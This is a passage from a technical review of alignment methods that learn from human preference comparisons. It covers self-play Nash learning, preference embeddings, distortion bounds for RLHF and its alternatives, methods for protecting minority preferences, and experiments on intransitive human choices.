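A simpler option is to take the rival answers from the current policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that training one policy is enough, because the game is symmetric and two players who start with the same policy and follow the same deterministic update rule stay identical. Its method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), has the policy write several answers to a prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward, and PPO is one of those the paper uses. Nash learning therefore changes the preference model and the objective, but it is compatible with PPO as the optimiser.

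For language models, the ideal version of the SPO update is

new π(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( δ · P(y preferred to π) )

SPPO, a related method with a confusingly similar name, approximates this update by regression, fitting the change in each answer's log-probability to the answer's estimated win rate.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, but the last policy need not. In the three-way cycle, a policy that gives mostly A will shift towards C, which beats A, then towards B, which beats C, and then back towards A. With a fixed step size, the exact update spirals slowly outwards, because every step lowers the product of the three probabilities, which is largest when they are equal. Using the average policy would mean keeping every past version of the model and picking one at random for each answer, which is impractical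 with models as large as modern language models.

Nash-MD avoids this problem by mixing in the reference policy. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) instead compute two updates per round. The first is a trial update based on win rates against the current policy. The algorithm then returns to the starting point and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. Because the real update responds to where the policy is heading, it damps the rotation in a cycle. Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round, and that noisy win rates leave a residual error without slowing the approach.

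Tiapkin and colleagues object that the practical form of this method needs answers drawn uniformly from all possible answers, almost all of which would be gibberish for a language model. They study plain self-play with a KL penalty, which they show is equivalent to IPO when the policy supplies both answers and the preference model labels them. Their proof that it converges requires a strong enough penalty. To remove that condition, they add a second anchor, so that the policy is penalised for moving away from either the reference policy or a recent version of itself. The recent version is updated as training proceeds, so it stabilises each stage without changing the solution that training converges to. In practice, it is a running average of the model's past parameters.

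| Method | Where the rival answers come from | What the convergence proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO | The current policy | The average of all policies |
| Nash-MD | A mixture of the current and reference policies | The final policy |
| EGPO | A trial update of the current policy | The final policy |
| Proximal-point self-play | The current policy, with a recent version as a second anchor | The final policy |

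### Representing cycles at lower cost

A preference model that reads two answers at a time needs a lot of computation when there are many answers. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 runs of the network, while a reward model can score them all in 100 runs. The order of the two answers can also change the prediction, even if developers shuffle the order during training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with preference embeddings. The network reads each answer once and outputs a short list of numbers, a vector, in place of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds that people prefer answer i to answer j are

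s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign, so their order cannot matter. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the reward.

Letting b vary makes cycles possible. The log-odds equal the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which reproduces the 2-to-1 majorities.

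More complicated patterns need more numbers, so Zhang and colleagues use several such pairs per answer and add up their contributions, with weights that depend on the prompt. They prove that k pairs per answer are enough to represent any set of preferences among k answers. A practical model uses a fixed number of pairs for an unlimited number of possible answers, so it can represent many cycles but not every pattern.

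### How often the solution has to mix

Nash learning is worthwhile only if cycles are common. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, barring ties, some set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no majority cycle. This holds for any way of assigning scores, not only the Bradley–Terry model. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

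The chance of a cycle rises quickly with the number of answers. If at least three labellers each rank n answers at random, the probability is at least 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A bound of the same form holds if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

A Nash policy may still give a single answer when preferences contain a cycle, because one answer may beat all the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the policy gives a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and otherwise mixes at least three answers. Under the same random rankings, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three labellers, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make it about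 a tenth as likely.

These results assume that shared tastes have a limited effect, so that as n grows, more and more answers are about as popular as the best one. They are therefore more informative about a set of good answers to a question of taste than about all possible answers to a factual question. Experiments are needed to determine whether real people's choices form cycles.

Mixing protects minorities only when the majorities form a cycle, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives A. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, Nash learning gives A 52% of the time and RLHF gives it 60%. IPO also gives A 52% of the time, so the smaller shift toward A comes from using win rates instead of log-odds, not from the game.

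### Objections

A randomised policy is hard to beat on average, but each user receives only one answer. In the three-way cycle, whichever answer appears, two thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative. Two patients who ask the same medical question could get different advice by chance, and Pásztor and colleagues note that such randomness is undesirable where consistency matters. When a user asks for a joke, variety is harmless and may be welcome. Any fixed choice in a cycle is also arbitrary, and it leaves the same people dissatisfied every time.

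Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to using averages because an answer that half of people love and half hate can have the same win rate as one everybody finds acceptable. They propose replacing the average with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and show that one policy playing against itself can still find the equilibrium. The version they analyse most closely penalises an answer that loses badly to some rival answers, but the win rate against each rival is still an average over people. Protecting people who hate a popular answer requires giving extra weight to bad outcomes across annotators, which their framework also allows.

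Nash learning optimises a policy against a preference model's predictions, just as PPO optimises one against a reward model, so errors in either model can lead the policy to favour worse answers. Small errors can also create false cycles. If 51% of people prefer one answer to another, underestimating that share by two percentage points reverses the predicted majority, and the policy may then mix answers that people rank consistently. *Jackpot!* raises a more basic doubt about whether showing someone two texts reveals what they prefer, since a reply that suits a comedy show may be wrong in an office. Using a preference model removes the assumptions of a single score, logistic noise and transitivity, but the method still pools all annotators and treats their choices as accurate evidence of what they prefer.

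Training also takes more computation. Swamy and colleagues point out that a preference model needs at least two answers to each prompt before it can rate either, whereas a reward model can score one answer alone. Nash-MD must also run the reference policy alongside the current one to generate the rival answers. DPO, by comparison, generates no new answers. Swamy and colleagues also tested noisy preferences in simulated control tasks by flipping some of the labels at random. Learning from a reward model sometimes worked noticeably better than learning directly from the comparisons, because fitting the model averaged out the noise. They did not train a preference model in those tests, and doing so might close the gap.

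### Taking turns

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomised answers by having the players move in sequence. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the leader writes an answer y, and the follower reads it and writes an answer y′ that people should prefer. Leaving out the KL penalties, the objective is

maximise over the leader: minimum over the follower of the average of P(y preferred to y′)

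The follower sees the leader's answer before replying, so the leader gains nothing by randomizing. The leader does best by choosing the answer that loses by the smallest margin to the follower's best reply. In the cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the leader gives A, and the follower replies with C, which wins by 60% to 40%. The follower would beat B with A by 65% to 35%, and C with B by 75% to 25%.

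This arrangement suits people who can ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups are equal and a user's favourite is A. A Nash policy produces A within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time, because each try is an independent draw. If the leader picks the first answer at random and the follower then responds to each previous answer, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because the follower goes through all three answers in turn. An RLHF policy that has settled on B will keep producing B on every try.

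The leader's rule has its own oddities. Suppose 49% of people rank an answer D first and the other 51% rank it last, while three other answers form a cycle with 2-to-1 majorities. The leader chooses D, because 49% of people prefer D in its worst matchup, compared with 33% for each of the others. A Nash policy would never give D, because a majority prefers every other answer to it.

One language model can act as both leader and follower. Pásztor and colleagues give it the user's prompt to get the leader's answer, then add the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" to get the follower's. The follower learns at a faster rate, so that the leader trains against replies that are close to the best available. In their main test, the follower's version beat the leader's in 60.5% of comparisons judged by the preference model. This gain need not involve cycles, because a second draft may be better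 than the first. The method also requires an extra generation for every answer, and the proof of convergence covers only the average of the policies.

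## How much is lost when people disagree, and methods that reduce the loss

RLHF and Nash learning both work from the share of people who prefer one answer to another, which doesn't show how much each person cares. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the majority values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the minority values A at 0.1 and B at 1.0. The average utility is then 0.40 for A and 0.70 for B.

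If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the two answers equal probability, RLHF and DPO produce a policy that gives A about 98% of the time. This training lowers average utility from 0.55 to 0.41. Nash learning also shifts the policy toward A, but less far, so it gives A 73% of the time.

### Why comparisons do not show how much people care

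No method could determine from these comparisons that B is better on average. The data would look the same if the 60% cared a lot and the 40% cared very little, and then A would have the higher average.

Random errors in people's choices make the problem easier, because someone who barely cares chooses less consistently than someone who cares a lot. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks A is σ(η · (u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's utility and η sets how reliably people choose the option they prefer. If η is 5, members of the majority pick A only 62% of the time, while members of the minority pick B 99% of the time. B then wins 62% of all comparisons, and RLHF, DPO and Nash learning all favour it. A wins most comparisons only if η is above about 16.

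Noise reveals only part of the missing information, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. At η = 5, a gap of 1 moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half as a gap of 0.1 does. Suppose 20% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. Each answer wins almost exactly half the comparisons, just as if everyone were indifferent, yet A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled comparisons could reliably identify the answer with the higher average utility only if choice probabilities were a linear function of the utility gap.

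Inferring the strength of people's preferences from the noise in their choices also assumes that everyone has the same η. A hurried annotator with strong preferences may choose as inconsistently as a careful annotator with weak ones, and a method that relies on noise will treat them alike.

### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio from voting theory:

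distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case

Distortion is a worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, and that everyone has the same η.

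Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data if each person makes only one comparison. Extending the 20/80 example to a large number of answers shows why. The 20% value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, and the 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison is then practically a coin flip, so no method can identify the special answer from the data, and any method will nearly always choose one of the others. People then get an average utility of 0.08 instead of a possible 0.20, a distortion of about 2.5.

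The worst case comes from making the majority's 0.1 ever smaller and adjusting the sizes of the groups to keep every comparison even. It gives

unavoidable distortion = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

| Choice sharpness η | How often people pick their favourite when the gap is 1 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
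| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows with η because more consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If people never make mistakes, the formula puts no finite limit on the loss. Voting theorists usually assume that voters make no mistakes, and they found that even the best randomised voting rule then has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates.

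Nash learning attains the unavoidable distortion exactly, so no method that uses one comparison per person has a better guarantee. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. If a person values two answers at u and v, then at η = 5

P(picks the first answer) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · u − 0.493 · v

The slope of the curve where the two utilities are equal is 1.25, and 0.493 is how far the curve rises above one half at the largest possible gap. The inequality holds when u is larger than v because the curve lies below its tangent, and it holds when v is larger because the curve lies below the straight line between its middle and its lower end.

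The right-hand side is linear, so averaging over people gives the same inequality for the overall win rate and the average utilities. A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Therefore

0 ≤ 1.25 · (average utility of the Nash policy) − 0.493 · (best average utility)

and the best average utility is at most 1.25 / 0.493, or 2.53, times what the Nash policy achieves. The argument doesn't depend on which pairs people compared or how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

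RLHF without a KL penalty picks the answer with the highest Borda score. That answer does well against the typical answer in the data, but it may lose to the best one. The proof therefore has to compare both the highest-scoring answer and the best answer with the typical one, which uses the inequality twice and squares the bound. Gölz and colleagues also show that when η is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about η, which is twice the distortion that no method can avoid. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

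The result also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. In the worst case, another model on the list could be about η times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

### Exponential loss, and a reply

To account for the KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Under this comparison, the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

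Their construction has three answers. Most comparisons involve C, which most people love, but the reference policy almost never writes C, so training can do little except move probability between A and B. Let η be 5, and suppose people have these utilities:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A has an average utility of 0.19 and B has 0.03. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats it 3.6% of the time and A only 3.2%, because the small minority chooses B so reliably. If C appears about 150 times as often as the others in the data, those rare wins determine the scores. RLHF then moves towards B, although 71% of people prefer A to B, and people get less than a sixth of the utility they could have had. In a similar population at η = 10, the utility they could have had is about 500 times what they get. If the two answers in a pair are not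 drawn independently, this ratio has no upper limit.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy generates. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the fitted rewards to a fixed range before the policy trains on them. Let B be a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, the worst-case distortion is of order η · B, apart from logarithmic factors. If the compared answers come from the reference policy itself, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant.

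*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but whole texts can easily produce a mismatch that large. By the paper's formula, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a distortion of 500 at η = 10 requires B to be about 50, so some answer would have to be e^50 times as likely in one distribution as in the other. If another model wrote the compared answers, and each word was on average 1.1 times as likely under that model as under the reference policy, the ratio for a 500-word answer would be 1.1^500, or about e^48.

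Much of that difference may be in wording that no reader cares about, so the bound probably overstates the danger. Still, the reply is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own reference policy's answers than for those who reuse a dataset of other models' answers.

### What the two analyses leave out

Both analyses assume that each individual's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the same η for everyone. Neither gives a useful guarantee in the opening example, where people choose without error. A developer also cannot work out η from pooled comparisons.

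Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately, so any errors a real model makes in generalising to new prompts come on top of the distortion.

Distortion is also a ratio, so it depends on where the utility scale starts. In the opening example, the highest average utility is 1.75 times A's. Adding 1 to every utility doesn't change what anyone prefers or how strongly, but it reduces the ratio to 1.21. The 0-to-1 scale also treats one person's utility of 0.5 as equal to another's, and we can't confirm this from any set of choices.

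A worst-case bound does not measure how much people lose on ordinary prompts, so Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't mean its answers will serve a given population better than RLHF's.

### Choosing a goal

Average utility is only one possible goal. The table shows what several goals would require in the opening example if the developer knew everyone's utilities.

| Policy | How often it gives A | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
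|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF at β = 0.1 | 98% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Match the share of people who prefer each answer | 60% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Maximise average utility | Never | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Give each group its own favourite | Always to the majority, never to the minority | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to do the best for the worst-off group:

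maximise over π: minimum over groups of the group's average utility

In the example, the method raises the majority's utility from 0.50 to 0.55, compared with always giving B, but nearly halves the minority's. Some people will think that is too large a loss for so small a gain. The method also has to compare utility levels across groups, but preference comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant.

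Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a more flexible version that maximises average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. The max-min rule is a special case. They measure gains and losses from a baseline of choosing at random between the two options, which removes the arbitrary constant. In the opening example, random choice gives both groups 0.55. With a loss limit of zero, the policy must give A half the time. With a limit of 0.02, the policy gives A 30% of the time and the average rises to 0.61. With a limit of 0.05, the policy can always give B.

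To make this computable for a whole model, they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One list of numbers, which they call the model's impact, then summarises how the model's choices affect everyone. Each person's welfare is a linear function of that list, so limits on harm become linear constraints. The method needs an estimate of each person's or group's preferences, including their strength, so pooled comparisons are not enough.

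### Giving each view its share

Other researchers object less to the lost utility than to the near-disappearance of the minority's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse" and attributes it to the KL penalty. Its remedy, preference matching, replaces that penalty with a term based on the policy's own probabilities. In its simplest form the objective is

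maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so its answer probabilities match the choice probabilities the reward model predicts. In the opening example, it answers A 60% of the time.

With more than two answers, matching the reward model is different from matching the population. In the five-annotator example, preference matching gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although 60% of the annotators rank A first and nobody ranks C first.

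Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, directly tie each answer's probability to the share of people who rank it first, requiring the probability to be at least some fraction of that share. They also limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that no group smaller than the whole population can make its favourite certain. Both RLHF and Nash learning violate these requirements when the policy is unconstrained. If two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in opinion switches the policy from always giving one to always giving the other.

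Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite would meet both requirements perfectly. But pairwise comparisons don't always reveal what share of people rank each option first. If half of people rank A above B above C and half rank them in the reverse order, every comparison splits evenly and nobody ranks B first. The comparisons also split evenly if all six rankings are equally common, but then a third of people rank B first.

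Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the data and choose a policy close to them. One constraint is that an answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it in every pairing. In the five-annotator example, the lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. These limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit.

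Proportionality ignores everything except first choices, so an answer that everyone ranks second is not guaranteed any probability. It also suits questions of taste better than questions of fact, because a false answer would get probability in proportion to the number of people who believe it. Kim and colleagues include a setting that developers can adjust to move the policy towards the Condorcet winner if they want more agreement with the majority.

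### Counting correct predictions

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps average utility as the goal and changes the reward model's loss. It attributes RLHF's bias to how much weight each person gets. When the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is an average of people's utilities, weighted by the variance of each person's choices, so people with the strongest preferences count least. For example, someone who picks one side 73% of the time has a variance of 0.20, while someone who picks it 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01.

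In a case based on their example, 70% of people gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose 10 units, with η = 1. Those who gain choose the option 73% of the time and those who lose almost never do, so it wins 51% of comparisons. RLHF therefore scores it higher than the alternative, even though its average effect is a loss of 2.3 units.

The sign estimator fits scores that predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, ignoring the size of the score gap. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it orders answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. Roughly, for everyone who values an answer some amount above the average, someone else must value it equally far below. One answer then beats another in more than half of their comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher. Standard economic models of varied tastes, which use normal distributions,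 satisfy this condition.

Neither the 70/30 case nor the opening example satisfies it. With only two options, the sign estimator follows the majority, so it makes the same mistake as RLHF in both cases. It can do better than RLHF when there are more answers or shared features, because RLHF's unequal weights can then reverse an order that the majorities get right.

In a simulation of people modelled on real users, the sign estimator's ranking differed from the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the standard loss. The simulation did not impose symmetry, which suggests that the method can work when that assumption is violated to some degree. For utilities that are weighted sums of features, the estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

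### Asking each person more than once

One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one divided into two firm camps, but two often are. Suppose annotators choose between a formal and a friendly answer on two similar prompts, and each style wins half the time on both prompts. A person's two choices will match half the time if nobody cares about style, and every time if there are two firm camps.

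Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how common each type of preference is. A developer could then pursue any of the goals in the table above. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking annotators for the best of three answers and recording how long they take to choose, since response time can indicate how strongly someone feels.

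The extra data only help a method that takes into account which choices came from the same person. RLHF and Nash learning pool all comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the same unavoidable distortion applies to them however many comparisons each person makes. It also applies to any other rule that gives little or no probability to an answer that loses to every other by majority vote. In the opening example, B is that answer, even though it has the higher average utility. A developer who wants to maximise average utility must therefore sometimes choose an answer that loses every majority vote.

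### Different answers for different groups

Every method described so far trains one policy for everybody. Chatbots often have information about their users from settings or past conversations, and can use it to give different people different answers. In the opening example, giving each group its favourite raises average utility to 0.76, which is higher than any single policy can achieve.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning in this way. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can train a separate Nash policy for each. But people usually belong to several groups, and K groups can form up to 2^K combinations, most of them with little data.

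Groupwise learning from human feedback keeps one policy and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the policies of the user's groups, asks the user to compare two answers, and updates those groups' policies and weights. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, no fixed policy is preferred to it on average within any group, so every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups need more.

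Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, divided into six overlapping groups by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They used the ratings as utilities and gave each algorithm one simulated comparison per person. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| No training: each coffee equally likely | 1.12 |
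| The same algorithm without the groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The two methods that trained one policy for everyone raised average utility but left some groups worse off than no training, as in the opening example, but here with real ratings. The simulated people chose without error, a case in which the theory provides no guarantee. Adding noise at η = 4 changed the results only slightly, to 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. Groupwise learning scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and no training 1.74.

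Both tests were small, with four or six fixed options, and neither involved training a language model. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, which favours a method that can use group differences. Treating ratings as utilities also assumes that a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another.

Giving different users different answers is also an option only when an answer mainly affects the person who reads it. A model that helps decide who receives a donated kidney has to follow one rule for everyone. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting even a personal assistant to each user can reinforce the views that user already holds.

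## Experiments on how people choose

The proofs about cycles and distortion describe what goes wrong if people's preferences have certain patterns, but only experiments can show how often those patterns occur. It is easy to confuse cycles in one person's preferences with cycles in majority preferences, which can arise even when every individual is consistent. A separate reward model for each person would work if only majority preferences cycle, but it would fail if individuals' own preferences do.

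### One person's choices between gambles

Most research on individuals uses gambles, because the prize and the chance of winning are easy to vary. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that people's preferences cycle predictably under the right conditions. Eight students chose between five gambles, seeing each of the ten pairs 20 times. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose slightly and the prize fell slightly. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the one with the bigger prize from any two neighboring gambles, but may prefer the last gamble to the first because the difference in probability between those two is too large to ignore. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, and by this standard nearly all the students had at least one cycle.

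Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Their example is a professor who always meets her student at the place closest to that day's classroom. On Mondays the alumni centre is closest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her preferences are consistent on any given day, even though they seem cyclic over the term. This is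 the same three-way majority cycle as before, with three days in place of three groups of voters.

They therefore propose a different test. If a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, even one that changes, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though this person's majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

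Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. One student significantly violated the model with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the other prizes. The test could have found more violations, because in simulations it rejected about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that break the model. Birnbaum (2010) also found that few individuals compare one feature at a time and ignore small differences, as the rules psychologists had proposed to explain cyclic choices require.

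These results support the view that people choose rationally more than they support the reward model. There is a sensible reason for the professor's choices, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them. A labeller who judges by accuracy on some days and by tone on others could produce the same pattern.

### Using response times

Choice frequencies alone couldn't settle the dispute, because critics could usually find some account of noise or changing tastes that fitted them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, added response times. People decide faster when one option is clearly better to them, so choices that go against a person's real preference tend to be slow. The method concludes that someone prefers x to y only if

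P(chooses x within t seconds) ≥ P(chooses y within t seconds), for every t

If this holds for every pair in a cycle, and strictly for at least one, no model in a very broad class can explain the cycle as transitive preferences plus random error. The class includes models in which preferences vary from moment to moment.

They applied the method to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people faced each pair of gambles at least 12 times. They looked at loops of gambles, meaning sets in which each gamble is compared with the next and the last with the first. The method could determine every preference around the loop for 21% of the loops in one dataset and 54% in the other. Of those, 19% and 14% respectively were truly nontransitive, which is about 4% of all loops in the first dataset and 6% to 8% in the second. These are minimum figures, because some undetermined loops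 may also be nontransitive.

In other words, the method confirmed 19% and 40% of the cycles that appeared in the choice frequencies, and the rest may or may not be noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' 2024 revision of the paper adds a rougher check based on decision times. In 54% and 90% of the apparent cycles, every decision was faster than that person's median, so hesitation is an unlikely explanation.

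The typical cycle resembles the one Tversky described. In one experiment, the gambles ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400, with the prize falling by $25 and the chance rising by three percentage points at each step. Some people chose the larger prize over a slightly better chance three times in a row, then preferred a 38% chance of $425 to the original 29% chance of $500.

The conclusion assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Someone who follows a quick rule, such as taking the bigger prize unless the odds are much worse, may answer fast without caring much. But a reward model trained on that person's choices would still have to fit the same cycle.

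### From gambles to answers

The researchers chose these gambles to provoke cycles, by having one number rise in small, even steps as the other falls. Chatbot answers usually differ in many ways at once, so the rates above are a poor guide to how often labellers cycle. Among other kinds of choice, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' review cites frequent violations for products with several features, such as sound systems and flight plans, but weaker evidence for hypothetical medical treatments.

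A similar chain could arise with text. Suppose each revision of a medical answer drops one minor caveat and reads a little better. A reader might prefer each revision to the one before it, yet prefer the original to the tenth revision, which is missing ten caveats. Training that repeatedly compares a policy's answers with slightly older ones could produce such a chain. To detect it, the same person would have to judge the same answers many times, but ordinary preference datasets record a single judgement per person.

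### Majority cycles among designers

Evidence on majority cycles is more direct. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared images that four text-to-image models had made from the same prompt. The designers judged the images on nine criteria, such as typography, colour harmony and overall preference, with 80 prompts per criterion. For every prompt, the researchers checked whether the panel's majority preferences formed a cycle. If all five designers ranked the images at random, 21.1% of prompts would produce a cycle.

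The actual rate was between 6% and 15%, below the chance rate on all nine criteria and significantly below it on four. The rate was lowest for whether the image contained the text the prompt asked for, a question that often has a right answer. Zhu and colleagues applied the same calculation to older datasets by drawing five people and four items at random. The last column below converts their rank correlations into the share of pairs that two people put in the same order.

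| What people ranked | Prompts or samples with a majority cycle | Pairs that two people order alike |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, at random | 21% | 50% |
| AI-made graphic designs, by criterion | 6% to 15% | 55% to 61% |
| Sushi | 11% | 57% |
| Films | 15% | 61% |
| AI-made photo-style images | 6% | 65% |

A cycle rate of 15% is not negligible, but it overstates how often a reward model would choose the wrong winner, because one of the four images may still beat the other three. But a chatbot can write far more than four answers, and Liu and colleagues proved that cycles become more likely as the number of options grows if people's shared tastes have only a limited effect. The panels were also small, and nearly half of all the votes split 3 to 2, so one changed vote could often create or remove a cycle. The rates may differ in a larger population.

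Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, plus individual noise, and that the low cycle rates rule out separate camps. The second conclusion goes too far. If three designers rank four images in one order and two rank them in exactly the reverse order, the panel is as divided as it could be, but every majority follows the three, so there is no cycle. Low cycle rates are evidence against camps whose rankings rotate, as in the three-way cycle, but they are little evidence for or against camps with opposite preferences.

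Individual designers produced no cycles in 3,600 sets of comparisons, but they kept comparing images until their ranking settled, so the procedure may have removed any inconsistency. The same result would be strong evidence for individual transitivity if the designers had judged each pair separately.

The same data provide a small test of whether scoring each image separately is enough to predict choices. A network that did this predicted 58.3% of the designers' choices, while one that read both images together predicted 61.1%. Almost all of the gain came on pairs where the panel split 3 to 2, and accuracy on unanimous pairs fell from 67.7% to 65.3%. This pattern could arise because the single-score assumption fails, or only because the second network is easier to train.

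### How much people disagree about answers

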